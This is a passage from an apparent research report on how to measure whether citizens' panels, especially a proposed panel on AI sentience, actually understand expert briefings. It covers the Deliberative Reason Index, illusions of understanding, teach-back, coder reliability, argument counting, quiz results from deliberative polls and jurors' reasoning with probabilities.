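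*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) added three Swiss groups, bringing the total to 22 cases and 427 people. The score rose significantly in 14 cases, fell significantly in one, and showed no clear change in the other seven. The paper also found two combinations of features that went with large improvements. In one, ordinary citizens discussed a fairly simple issue, such as where to build a bridge, and had a lot of influence on the decision. In the other, they had thorough group building and plenty of time, but little direct influence on the decision and no vote at the end.

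A sentience panel would not fit either description very well, because the issue is far from simple and most designs end with a vote. One combination associated with poor results was a short meeting with a vote, no serious group building and little influence on policy. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned a discussion into a contest between fixed positions. But none of the 22 groups had both a vote and thorough group building, so nobody knows whether group building would offset the effects of a vote. The study also shares 19 of its cases with the earlier one, so it mostly re-examines the same evidence.

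### Can a confused group score well?

Niemeyer and colleagues could analyze only 387 (54%) of the 722 people who deliberated in the original 19 forums. If people who felt lost were less likely to complete both surveys, the groups would look more coherent than they were. A group can also look more coherent because some members leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest skeptics walked out when they realized that their views would not prevail, and the remaining members then scored higher on the index. Their departure could have raised the score even if nobody had learned anything.

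The score also depends on which statements the researchers choose. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of reasons and policies must include everything that matters to a participant. Ana might want a moratorium because she thinks ordinary chips could support consciousness, while Ben prefers a voluntary code because he thinks only living things can be conscious. Their different reasons would explain their disagreement about policy. But if none of the statements mentioned living bodies, Ana and Ben would appear to share nearly all their reasons, and the index would count them as inconsistent. A researcher who had never heard of biological naturalism could easily leave such statements out.

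A more basic problem is that the index can rate two people as consistent when their answers are barely correlated. Suppose two panelists are so confused that they answer at random. Their correlations might be 0.05 for the statements and −0.05 for the policies. The distance is then only about 0.07, so the index rates them as almost perfectly consistent. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) simulated groups that answered at random, found average scores of about 0.3 to 0.6, depending on group size, and proposed a change to the formula to address the problem.

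Niemeyer and colleagues had associated random answers with scores near 0, but if the simulations are right, the Queensland jury's final score of 0.49 is no higher than a group might get by chance. However, the graph of the jurors' pairs shows that they had come to agree about policies as well as reasons, a pattern that random answers wouldn't produce. Nobody could tell this from the score alone, and a briefing that left people thoroughly confused might even raise a low score. Researchers can guard against this with a permutation test, which shuffles the answers many times to find what scores chance would produce. The free software in *Package {deliberr}* includes one.

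A panel can give thoughtful answers and still share a mistake. For example, all its members might leave the briefing believing that, according to global workspace theory, any system that talks fluently is conscious. They might then agree strongly with the statement "Today's chatbots meet the conditions of a leading scientific theory" and rank strict protections first. If two members have correlations of 0.9 for both the statements and the policies, the pair's distance is 0. With pairs like this, the panel would get an excellent score for reasoning even though its members had misunderstood the theory.

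Something similar could have happened in Queensland. The index only compares the members' answers with one another, so it doesn't measure whether they were right about factual questions, such as whether erosion from the track was permanently damaging the reefs. Organizers who wanted to know whether a panel had understood the theories would still need a test with an answer key.

Niemeyer and colleagues considered whether pressure to conform could produce a high score. If members gave in to the majority on policy but kept their own reasons, their agreement on policy would match their agreement on reasons less closely, and the score would fall. If they gave in on both, the score would rise. But the graphs show greater consistency even among pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and policies, which conformity would not explain. Members also filled in their surveys privately, so they had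 nothing to gain socially from pretending to agree.

Asking members for their opinions in private is a good way to address the worry that they pretend to agree. It helps less with members who sincerely adopt a view because everyone around them seems to hold it, since their private answer would be the same. Most members start with no firm opinion on this subject, so sincere imitation seems the more likely problem.

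Experts could also supply a ready-made framework that links certain reasons to certain policies, and members might absorb it without noticing. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that this could raise the score. They think it unlikely when speakers disagree with one another, and they found no sign of it in their data. They also see nothing wrong with members adopting an expert's framework after thinking it over.

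The residents of Far North Queensland probably knew something about roads and rainforests before any expert spoke to them, and could compare what they heard with what they knew. Members of a sentience panel would get nearly everything they knew about the theories from the speakers. If all the speakers took computational functionalism for granted, the members might too, and their reasons and policies would fit together closely. Someone would have to ask them to find out whether each member had considered the alternative and rejected it or had never realized there was one.

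## What do interviews and participants' own explanations reveal?

Evaluators of citizens' panels often collect only self-reported understanding, with questions such as "Did you understand the talk on global workspace theory?", and treat the answers as evidence of learning. Asking "How would you explain that theory to a neighbor?" gets an explanation that somebody else can check.

Involve's *Summary of Participant Evaluations* reports that members of the Citizens' Assembly for Northern Ireland, which discussed social care for older people, rated their own knowledge at 5 out of 10 on average when they arrived and at 7.6 after one weekend. By the end of the second weekend, the average was 3.6 points above the starting average. Involve took this as a strong sign that members had become much more knowledgeable. They probably had learned a good deal, but the ratings measure only how much they thought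 they knew.

### The embryo-editing jury

Twenty-one British people who had genetic conditions, or had relatives who did, spent four days on a citizens' jury in September 2022. They considered whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Curato, Parry and van Dijk drew on an unusual amount of evidence for their *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*. They gave jurors a questionnaire every day, watched the discussions, sat in on the organizers' debriefings and interviewed the expert speakers. They also used what jurors said on camera about the experience in a "diary room", a makeshift film studio.

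The questionnaires covered whether the speakers had provided enough information, whether the booklet was helpful, and whether jurors understood the purpose of the jury and the roles of the people running it. Of the 21 jurors, 18 answered the question about information. Most felt they had enough, but some of the other three may have felt lost. The evaluation reports no test of whether jurors understood the genetics, so we don't know how many could have explained, for instance, why a change made to an embryo may pass to that person's children. Curato and colleagues had other aims, such as helping the organizers make daily adjustments and judging whether the process was fair.

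The experts were impressed. The director of a genetics and fertility charity said that jurors were "asking great questions", and another expert thought that going from table to table helped people understand. These impressions have the same weaknesses as Birch's impressions of the genome-editing dialogues.

Observing the jury revealed more about comprehension than the questionnaires did. Facilitators noticed that the wording of the main question confused some jurors, and the project leader explained it the next day. Some jurors asked whether the phrase "any circumstances" would push people toward "yes". They had evidently noticed how little a "yes" would commit them to. This is good evidence that they understood the question, but it doesn't show whether they understood the science.

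The diary room could have been a good place to check what jurors understood. Some were more critical of the process on camera than they had been in the jury room, so they might also have been more willing to admit confusion there. But the conversations were about what jurors had found enlightening or difficult, and nobody seems to have asked them to explain how embryo editing works. Even if someone had, these jurors would probably have explained their subject better than a panel on AI sentience would explain its own, because they had lived with genetic conditions and many had presumably heard doctors talk about inheritance for years.

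### The People's Panel on AI

In late 2023, 11 members of the public chosen by lottery spent four days in London following the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. They listened to panel sessions, questioned experts and made seven recommendations. Connected by Data, the campaign group behind the project, says the results "prove" that the public can understand AI, and can do so quickly and fairly cheaply.

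It qualifies the claim straight away, saying that the public may not immediately understand the technical details of how programmers write algorithms, but that people quickly grasp how AI affects their lives. Its evidence is the recommendations and the reactions of people who met the panel. One listener found it humbling to hear members ask what AI would mean for their jobs or for a disabled neighbor. A panelist called Janet described waking at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day.

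All this shows that the members were committed and asked about things that matter, but not what they understood, so "prove" is much too strong a word. Richard Milne, who advised the project, came closer to explaining its success when he said that such conversations are hardly about AI at all. They are about people's lives, on which people are the experts. A panel on AI sentience wouldn't have that advantage, because its members would need to know what goes on inside a system that may have no effect on their lives.

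People can easily mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" The person wants to know which button to press, and would be puzzled by an answer about radio waves. A panelist could likewise say truthfully that she now understands AI, meaning that she knows what it may do to her job, but have no idea whether its parts share information in the way global workspace theory requires.

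### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can be sincerely wrong about how well they understand a mechanism. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil discovered this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they knew how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower than they had at first.

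People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Theories of consciousness are largely about mechanisms, so panelists' self-reports may be least reliable on this part of the briefing.

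Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, checked people's ratings of their own understanding by having five trained judges rate their explanations on the same scale. In the third study, 242 adults rated their understanding of two everyday devices at 4.22 on average. After trying to explain the devices, they lowered their rating to 3.82, but the judges gave the explanations only 2.92. Trying to explain had closed less than a third of the gap between the participants' initial ratings and the judges' ratings.

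Their second study, of 202 people, nearly all students, had a different result. Self-ratings fell from 3.38 to 3.13, but the judges' ratings were slightly higher than both. If the judges were right, the participants' initial self-ratings were about right on average, and explaining made them too modest. So a fall in someone's self-rating doesn't prove that she was overconfident before.

The fall in her rating may not be specific to the thing she explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In the experiment below, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

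| What was rated | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device the person explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The five devices the person did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All six devices, by people who copied text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

People who had struggled to explain how a zipper works became less sure that they understood helicopters. Some of this drop in confidence came from answering twice, since it also happened in the comparison group. So if a panelist tries to explain global workspace theory and then lowers her rating of how well she understands integrated information theory, she may have lost some confidence in general without finding a gap in her knowledge of that theory.

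These experiments apply only partly to panels. People have used zippers since childhood, and that familiarity may make them overconfident. Most panelists would be new to the theories and might start out humble. Any overconfidence would probably come from the briefing itself. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overrate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They follow the explanation at one level and assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. A very clear speaker could therefore raise panelists' confidence much more than their understanding.

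Familiar scientific subjects show a similar gap. In the international survey described in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, more than 70% of people said they could explain climate change. When they had to pick the accepted definition from three options, and then the accepted explanation from another three, 41% got both right.

### When learning doesn't raise the rating

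Self-reports can also miss learning that has taken place. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people without technical knowledge of AI, 31 in eight small groups and 12 on their own. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about a real Austrian system, never put into use, for predicting which job-seekers would find work, and then rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They could then consult 36 printed sheets of questions and answers about the system, and had to complete four tasks about an imaginary job-seeker called Harald, such as working out how the system would classify his chances, before rating their understanding again.

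Afterwards, 20 people gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Yet several who hadn't raised their rating said in the interview that they understood the system better. One said her understanding had been "good" both times, but the second "good" was much better informed. Schmude and colleagues call this "calibrating understanding". People judge what they know against what they think there is to know, and they had learned from the sheets how much more there was. The researchers suggest also asking people how much information they feel they have, and interpreting the two ratings together.

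This could easily happen on a sentience panel. Someone who arrives thinking the only question is whether machines have souls might rate her understanding at 4. Three weekends later, she can describe four theories and knows that specialists disagree about all of them, but she may well rate herself at 4 again, or at 3.

The ratings were also a poor guide to who could do the tasks. Four people rated themselves 4 out of 5 at the end but got only one task right, while three others rated themselves 2 and got three right. The tasks were a crude test, though. Each offered only two or three answers, so someone guessing at random would get 1.7 right on average, and members of a group could work out the answers together.

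The recorded conversations were more revealing. In one task, participants had to decide whether Harald could change the data that the system stored about him, for example to correct it. One group member went through the list and reasoned that Harald couldn't change his age but could get married, have children or switch careers. She thought the question was about changing his life, not correcting his record. The group settled on "yes", and someone who saw only that answer would not have known about her misunderstanding. Another participant compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." A panelist could have the same trouble with a talk on integrated information theory, and asking whether the language was clear would not reveal it.

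### Asking people to explain it back

Doctors have the same problem when they need a patient's consent to an operation or send someone home with instructions. One remedy is teach-back, in which the doctor asks the patient to explain the information in their own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the doctor explains it differently and asks again.

Many professionals think they check understanding when they don't. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, mostly by asking whether they had any questions. Only 35% said they used teach-back. The paper contrasts this with an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, in which staff failed to confirm understanding nearly 83% of the time. It also cites the objection that people can't judge their own understanding, and that someone who has missed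 the main point may not know what to ask. If a moderator asks for questions after a talk on consciousness and gets none, that is very weak evidence that the panel understood it.

Teach-back seems to help patients. The review *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites an analysis in which interactive ways of explaining an operation, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than others. But discharge instructions are short, and a patient who can repeat them accurately knows most of what she needs. Repeating an expert's sentence about broadcasting shows only that a panelist can recall it, so an evaluator would also have to test discrimination and application.

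Teach-back teaches people as well as testing them, because it includes correcting their explanations. Researchers at a Dutch hospital separated the teaching from the testing in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*. They scored one group of emergency patients after the usual discharge conversation and a later group after a conversation that included teach-back. An evaluator who wants to know what a panelist learned from the talks should similarly record the panelist's first explanation before anyone corrects it.

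### Scoring an answer

To compare explanations, researchers usually write a list of points that a good answer should contain, and two coders score every answer without seeing each other's marks. Suppose an interviewer asks a panelist to explain global workspace theory, say how it differs from another theory, and say what it implies about a chatbot. Here is an invented answer:

> "It's like a theater. There's loads going on backstage, and whatever gets into the spotlight is what you're conscious of, because then the whole audience can see it. The other theories are more about the brain. So a chatbot would be conscious, because millions of people read what it writes."

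Two imaginary coders might score it like this:

| A good answer says that | Relevant words | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many specialized processes work at once | "loads going on backstage" | 1 | 1 |
| They compete to get information into a workspace | "whatever gets into the spotlight" | 1 | 0 |
| The workspace broadcasts that information to the system's other processes | "the whole audience can see it" | 1 | 0 |
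| The theory differs from a named rival in a particular way | "more about the brain" | 0 | 0 |
| A chatbot is a candidate only if its own parts share information like this | "millions of people read what it writes" | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

The panelist has remembered a good image and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the theory, the audience is the rest of the system, such as its memory and planning. She seems to think the audience is the public, but by that reading a newspaper would be conscious. On a closed quiz she would probably have chosen "the system broadcasts it widely" and been marked correct.

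Coder A gave her credit for the theater and treated the last sentence as a separate mistake. Coder B thought the last sentence showed that she had misunderstood the audience all along, and also didn't think the word "gets" implied competition. Both readings are reasonable. The interviewer could have settled the larger disagreement by asking "Who is in the audience?" With a leading question such as "You mean the other parts of the system, don't you?", the panelist could have said yes and received credit for something only the interviewer knew. Interviewers who have spent three weekends with a panel will want its members to do well, so it is safer to write the follow-up questions in advance and have someone from outside ask them.

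### How far can coders be trusted?

Simple percentages make coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 panelists deserves the point about broadcasting. Each gives the point to 32 people, and they agree about 34 of the 40, or 85%. But if each had handed out 32 points at random, they would both have said yes to about 64% of the panelists and both said no to 4%, which makes 68% agreement by luck alone. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

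(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so these coders are only about halfway between the two. They would need to discuss the disputed answers, make the list of points more precise and score a new set of answers.

Using more coders also helps. In the first study by Körner and colleagues, the reliability of a single judge's ratings of how people explained devices was 0.57, where 1 would mean that the judges' ratings matched perfectly. The reliability of the average of all five was 0.86. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* judges from the reliability *r* of one:

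*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.57 between judges, the combined ratings of two judges would have a reliability of about 0.73. That may be enough to describe a panel as a whole, but it is rather low for deciding whether a particular member has understood. In the two later studies a single judge reached 0.85 and 0.88, so good agreement is possible. However, everyone accepts the same account of how a zipper works, whereas coders of answers about consciousness would depend on a list of points approved by supporters of the rival theories.

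Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong, most obviously when they all overrate people who speak well. A panelist who talks about "global availability across specialized modules" may be repeating a phrase from a talk, while one who says "all the bits of it get told the same thing" may have worked it out for herself. Coders can reduce this bias by reading transcripts without names and by marking one point at a time across the whole panel, so that a good first answer doesn't affect the marks for later ones. They also shouldn't know which interviews took place before the briefing. A transcript still shows a person's vocabulary, so the best protection is probably the question about a new case, where a borrowed phrase helps little.

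Some people will do badly because of the setting. In the Austrian study, a job-seeker in one of the groups gave up on a task, saying "I'm too stupid for that", and another said that everything had already been said. People interviewed alone got about three tasks right on average, compared with about two in the groups. This is weak evidence for private interviews, because they were mostly university graduates, but it is a reason not to judge a quiet panelist by what she says in front of the others.

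Coders can also compare answers in pairs and judge which is better, which is often quicker than scoring each answer against a list. But this only ranks the answers, and the best explanation from a confused panel may still be poor.

### Counting arguments

A panelist who has to weigh policies also needs to know why other people disagree with her. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir measured this by asking people for the reasons behind their own opinion and the reasons someone with the opposite opinion might give. A person gets one point for each relevant reason on either side.

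Suppose a panelist wants a moratorium on research that might create sentient AI. She says that such systems might suffer, that there could be millions of copies, and that it would be terrible if they were in pain. The third reason repeats the first, so she gets two points for her own side. Asked why anyone would oppose a moratorium, she says "because they only care about money". Few opponents would recognize this accusation as their reason, so a strict coder would give her no points for the other side. If she later says that a moratorium might delay useful medical research for the sake of systems that probably feel nothing, she gets two points for the other side, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

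Stanford's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* describes a deliberative poll held on 27 January 2007, in which a random sample of local parents, both Protestant and Catholic, discussed the future of their children's schools. Their quiz scores rose sharply, but a parent can learn many facts about schools without learning why a parent from the other community wants something different. To find out whether parents learned those reasons, researchers have to ask for them and count them.

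They also have to compare the same people before and after the discussions. In Omagh, 565 people answered the first survey and 121 answered the one afterward, according to slides published by the research center ARK (2018). Cappella and colleagues found that people who could give more arguments were more likely to attend online discussion groups during an American presidential campaign. If the same was true in Omagh, the people who came would have given more arguments than the full sample even if they had learned nothing that day.

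Counting participants' arguments works well for the policy questions on a sentience panel but less well for the theories of consciousness, because coders count any relevant reason, even a false one. For example, a participant arguing for protecting chatbots would earn a point for the false claim that "global workspace theory says that anything that talks fluently is conscious." The wiki page *Argument repertoire* notes that high scorers tend to be more educated and more interested in politics, and warns that they may simply be people who like debating. Coders could mark each reason for accuracy as well as relevance to deal with the false ones. A taste for debate is harder to correct for, but comparing each participant's count with their own earlier count at least keeps evaluators from mistaking it for something the panel taught.

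### What it would cost

The individual interviews in the Austrian study took about an hour each. At that rate, interviewing a panel of 40 would take 40 hours before any scoring, and a second round to measure change would double that. A 15-minute interview about one theory and one new case would be more realistic. Forty of those would take 10 hours, and two coders spending 10 minutes each on every transcript would need about 13 more hours between them. Two rounds would take about 47 hours, not counting transcription or training the coders.

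Organizers could save money by interviewing only some members, as long as they chose them at random instead of asking for volunteers. But a small sample can miss the members who don't understand the material. If four of the 40 members can't explain any of the theories, a random sample of 12 will include none of them about 22% of the time.

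## Can people learn this much in a few weekends?

Even a well-designed test of a sentience panel might show only that a few weekends were too short. We can't tell from the embryo-editing jury or the People's Panel on AI whether a few weekends would be enough, because nobody reported testing what their members had learned. Better evidence comes from researchers who taught people about nanotechnology, school policy, immigration or AI and then quizzed them.

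| Subject | People | Teaching and discussion | Quiz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, first experiment | 192 students | A lecture, a video, 2,500 words of reading and 40 to 50 minutes in class | Repeated questions | 45% correct before, 70% after |
| Nanotechnology, second experiment | 278 students | The same, with 4,500 words of reading | Five repeated questions | 58% before, 72% after |
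| Pittsburgh's schools | 568 residents | 80 minutes of reading, then three hours of discussion or private thought | 12 questions, afterward only | 73% |
| Immigration | 2,222 Americans, most of them in comparison groups | Some reading and an hour online, including 35 minutes with a member of Congress | Six questions before and a week after | From the 50th to the 73rd percentile |
| AI glasses | 319 Americans | Briefing papers, videos, small groups and questions to experts | Five questions before and after | 38% before, 51% after |

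### Science students and nanotechnology

Most people start out knowing very little about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a meter), as they do with consciousness science. *Prompting Deliberation about Nanotechnology* (PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in an introductory biology course at a large American university. Most of the students said they were at best slightly familiar with nanotechnology. The students heard a lecture on ethical and legal issues in science, watched a short video and read a background document as homework. The following week they spent a class considering invented scenarios, such as a future use of nanotechnology to improve human memory.

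Scores on the repeated questions rose by 25 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second, which compares well with the average gain of 14 points at deliberative polls. But most of the students were majoring in science, and some questions were as simple as how many nanometers are in a meter. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the lessons. In the first experiment, students answered some of the questions immediately before the reading, which probably helped. In the second, they had answered them at least a week earlier, which may be one reason for the smaller gain.

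The experiments were mainly meant to find out which parts of a deliberation help people learn. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned each student one of three sets of instructions for the reading. Some students listed five things they had learned or found striking. Others listed the arguments for and against the technology and its regulation. The rest learned a method for analyzing arguments, practiced it on a sample problem and applied it to the reading.

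Students who took the lesson in critical thinking rated their boredom at 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who simply listed five things. In the second experiment, a few gentle prompts replaced the lesson, and students who got them said they read more carefully. Neither version had any detectable effect on what students knew at the end. Some students in the second experiment also got a document organized by topic, while others got one that set opposing views side by side, and this made no difference either.

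These results are only a weak reason not to present theories of consciousness side by side in a briefing. The quiz tested facts about nanotechnology, but a side-by-side layout should mainly help people see how two positions differ. The results are a better reason not to spend a panel's first morning on a general course in critical thinking.

### Does discussion help people learn?

PytlikZillig and colleagues also had some students discuss the scenarios in small groups while others worked through them alone. Students in groups felt much more engaged, but overall they knew no more at the end than those who worked alone. In the second experiment, men in groups scored about eight points lower on the repeated questions than men who worked alone, while women's scores were about the same either way. The researchers tested many such combinations, so this difference may be due to chance.

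*Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project* (Muhlberger and Weber, 2006) found much the same among adults. Each of the 568 participants spent a day on a university campus considering what Pittsburgh should do about its public schools, including whether to close some. Everyone had two 40-minute reading sessions. After each one, some people spent 90 minutes in discussion, face to face or online, while others spent that time thinking about the material alone.

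Participants averaged 73% on a 12-question quiz at the end of the day, when random guessing would have produced about 25%. Muhlberger and Weber didn't give the quiz beforehand because they thought the questions would affect how people behaved, so they couldn't measure how much people learned. But few participants probably knew the answers already, since the information came from government and think-tank reports and hadn't appeared in the local news. People who discussed the material did no better than people who thought about it alone. Near-perfect scores don't explain this, since only 43 of 554 people answered every question correctly.

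Muhlberger and Weber also cite an Australian citizens' jury whose 12 members seemed to learn from briefings and from questioning experts, but not from the discussion that followed. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the others.

Discussion could still be useful to a sentience panel. These quizzes mostly tested recall, and someone who has confused two theories may not notice until she tries to explain one to someone else. Muhlberger and Weber suggest that discussion might help people grasp concepts or understand opposing views. Their participants also seem to have wanted it. Several who had to think alone were bored and disappointed, and one asked why she had been "punished".

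They advise setting aside time for reading at the event, because some people won't do it at home, perhaps especially those with little money or education. A panel on AI sentience could easily do this. An hour of reading about integrated information theory might teach members more of the facts than another hour of discussing it, although discussion could be the better way to find out what they had misunderstood.

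### A reason to learn

People may learn more if they expect to use what they learn. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011), in *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics*, tested this in the summer of 2006 with the help of 12 members of the US House of Representatives. Small groups of voters received background reading and then met their own representative online to discuss immigration. They typed questions and listened to the answers for 35 minutes, then talked among themselves in a chat room for 25 minutes. One comparison group received only the reading, and another received nothing.

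A week later, the researchers asked everyone six questions, such as whether living in the United States illegally was a felony at the time. The representatives didn't know about the quiz, and nobody told the voters they would be tested. After adjusting for people who dropped out or ignored their instructions, Esterling and colleagues estimated that the sessions and the reading together would move an average person from the 50th to the 73rd percentile of knowledge about immigration policy. People who attended a session also did clearly better than those who only received the reading.

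This seems to contradict the results from Pittsburgh, but people there took the quiz on the same day they attended, so they had no time to go home and find out more. Esterling and colleagues counted how many of the six answers came up correctly in each session, and found that this number had little to do with how much people learned. They concluded that most of the learning happened outside the sessions. People who had attended were more likely to believe that citizens have a duty to keep informed, and to have talked about immigration outside the study.

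If this explanation is right, several separate weekends should work better than the same number of consecutive days, as Canadian and Australian organizers of citizens' juries already believe. Members of a sentience panel would have a strong reason to learn, because a government might act on their verdict. But what they found at home would matter more than it did for immigration. People can probably find the right answer when they look up the legal status of illegal residence, but if they look up whether AI is conscious, they may find a confident video by a supporter of one theory, or ask a chatbot. Organizers could give members a short reading list that supporters of the rival theories had checked.

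### What people learned at polls on AI

Stanford researchers have run several deliberative polls on AI, some with the companies that sell it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes one on AI glasses, which it organized with Meta in November 2025. Participants received briefing materials and could watch video versions of them. They met online in small groups moderated by software and put questions to experts.

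Participants answered five multiple-choice questions before and after the event. "Frontier AI" usually means the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a "hallucination" is a false statement that a language model outputs as fact.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is frontier AI? | 51% | 79% | 28 |
| What are AI wearables? | 46% | 60% | 14 |
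| What is a hallucination? | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| How do AI models learn? | 40% | 47% | 7 |
| What kind of data do language models use? | 12% | 13% | 1 |

Participants became much better at recognizing definitions but learned little about how AI works. That is discouraging for a sentience panel, because most theories of consciousness are about how a system works internally. A panelist who knows what "global workspace" means but doesn't know how a chatbot produces its answers couldn't judge whether the chatbot has one.

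The results are less discouraging if nobody tried to teach the participants how AI works. According to the Lab, the briefing covered definitions, uses and limitations, along with arguments for and against various policies. The question about data may also have been a poor one. A score of 13% would be well below chance on a question with four options and one right answer, so many people may have chosen the same wrong answer, or they may have had to pick several right ones.

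A comparison group also completed the surveys before and after the event. The Lab used this group to check that participants resembled other people in background and initial opinions, but published no quiz scores for it. Some of the participants' gains may therefore have come from seeing the same questions twice.

Participants became more willing to give opinions, even though they had learned little about how AI works. The share with no view on whether the glasses should decide for themselves when to record fell from 13% to 4%. This is reasonable for a question about privacy, since people can object to being filmed without knowing how a model learns. A similar fall on a sentience panel would be more worrying, because whether an AI is sentient may depend on how it works.

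These polls also involve far less teaching than a citizens' jury would. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had two sessions of about three hours, according to Democracy Technologies, each with a small-group discussion followed by questions to six experts. The assembly in Snohomish County worked for roughly 25 to 35 hours. With that much time, a sentience panel could spend a whole day on how AI systems work and still have more time left than the Meta participants had in total.

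For the other polls on AI, Stanford's public summaries describe opinions instead of quiz results:

- **AI agents, October 2024.** Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how software that acts on a user's behalf should behave. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) mentions a comparison group of 1,033 people, meant to show that the event had caused any changes.
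- **AI policy, October 2025.** In the national poll on regulating AI that makes decisions about people, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had comparison groups of 273 people from across the country and 67 from Colorado.
- **AI agents, November 2025.** The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, and were open to riskier ones if there were safeguards. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part.

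Another poll asked people whether public authorities should use AI in making decisions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants became more supportive after learning about particular uses. The poll had a comparison group, so the event itself probably caused the change. But as the polls in Manchester and Brussels showed, a change of opinion is not enough to establish that people understood what they heard.

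### Learning to reason with probabilities

A panelist could understand every theory and still draw the wrong conclusion from a number. Research on juries is useful because jurors also have to combine an expert's figures with everything else they know, and most have no training in statistics.

Suppose a DNA sample from a crime scene matches a suspect, and one person in 10,000 would match by chance. A juror might conclude that the chance that the sample came from someone else is only 1 in 10,000. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) calls this the prosecutor's fallacy. If 500,000 other people could have left the sample, about 50 of them would match too. Without any other evidence, the suspect is one of 51 equally likely people, so the chance that the sample is his is about 2%.

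Thompson and Schumann also described the opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss the match as worthless because so many other people would match, even though the match has narrowed the field from half a million people to 51. In their experiments, some of the students acting as jurors made the first mistake and others made the second.

A sentience panel could easily make the first mistake. Suppose an expert reports that an AI has passed a test that only 5% of non-sentient systems would pass. A panelist might conclude that the AI is 95% likely to be sentient. But suppose her credence was 2% before the test, and she thinks a sentient system would pass 90% of the time. She can count 1,000 equally likely possibilities, as in the example of the chatbot that said it was in pain. The AI is sentient and passes in 18 of them, and it isn't sentient but still passes in 49,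 so her credence should be 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

Counting cases like this, instead of multiplying percentages, is called using natural frequencies. In *Communicating Statistical Information* (2000), Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues gave German law students and legal professionals court files containing DNA evidence. When the files gave probabilities, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA. When the files gave the same figures as natural frequencies, 68% of the professionals and 44% of the students got it right. Participants were also less likely to find the defendant guilty when the figures were natural frequencies.

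People can learn to convert probabilities into frequencies themselves. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) used a computer tutorial to teach some people to do this and others to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the frequency group did better at first and remembered the method for longer.

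Natural frequencies make the calculation easier, but more than half of the law students still got it wrong, and a panel chosen by lottery would include many people with less education. For *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a mock trial involving DNA evidence. Those with more education, and those who had taken more science and mathematics courses, understood the evidence better.

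Natural frequencies could also create a new misunderstanding on a sentience panel. The 50 other people who match in a DNA case really exist, whereas the 1,000 possibilities are only different ways the world might be. A panelist who forgets this might think a credence of 27% means that 27 out of every 100 copies of the AI can suffer, but identical copies would presumably either all be sentient or all lack sentience. Trainers would have to explain the difference and test whether panelists understood it.

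### Forecasts that nobody can score

Short training can also improve predictions about the real world. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of international events. Some first took a course of less than an hour that taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened in the past. Their forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

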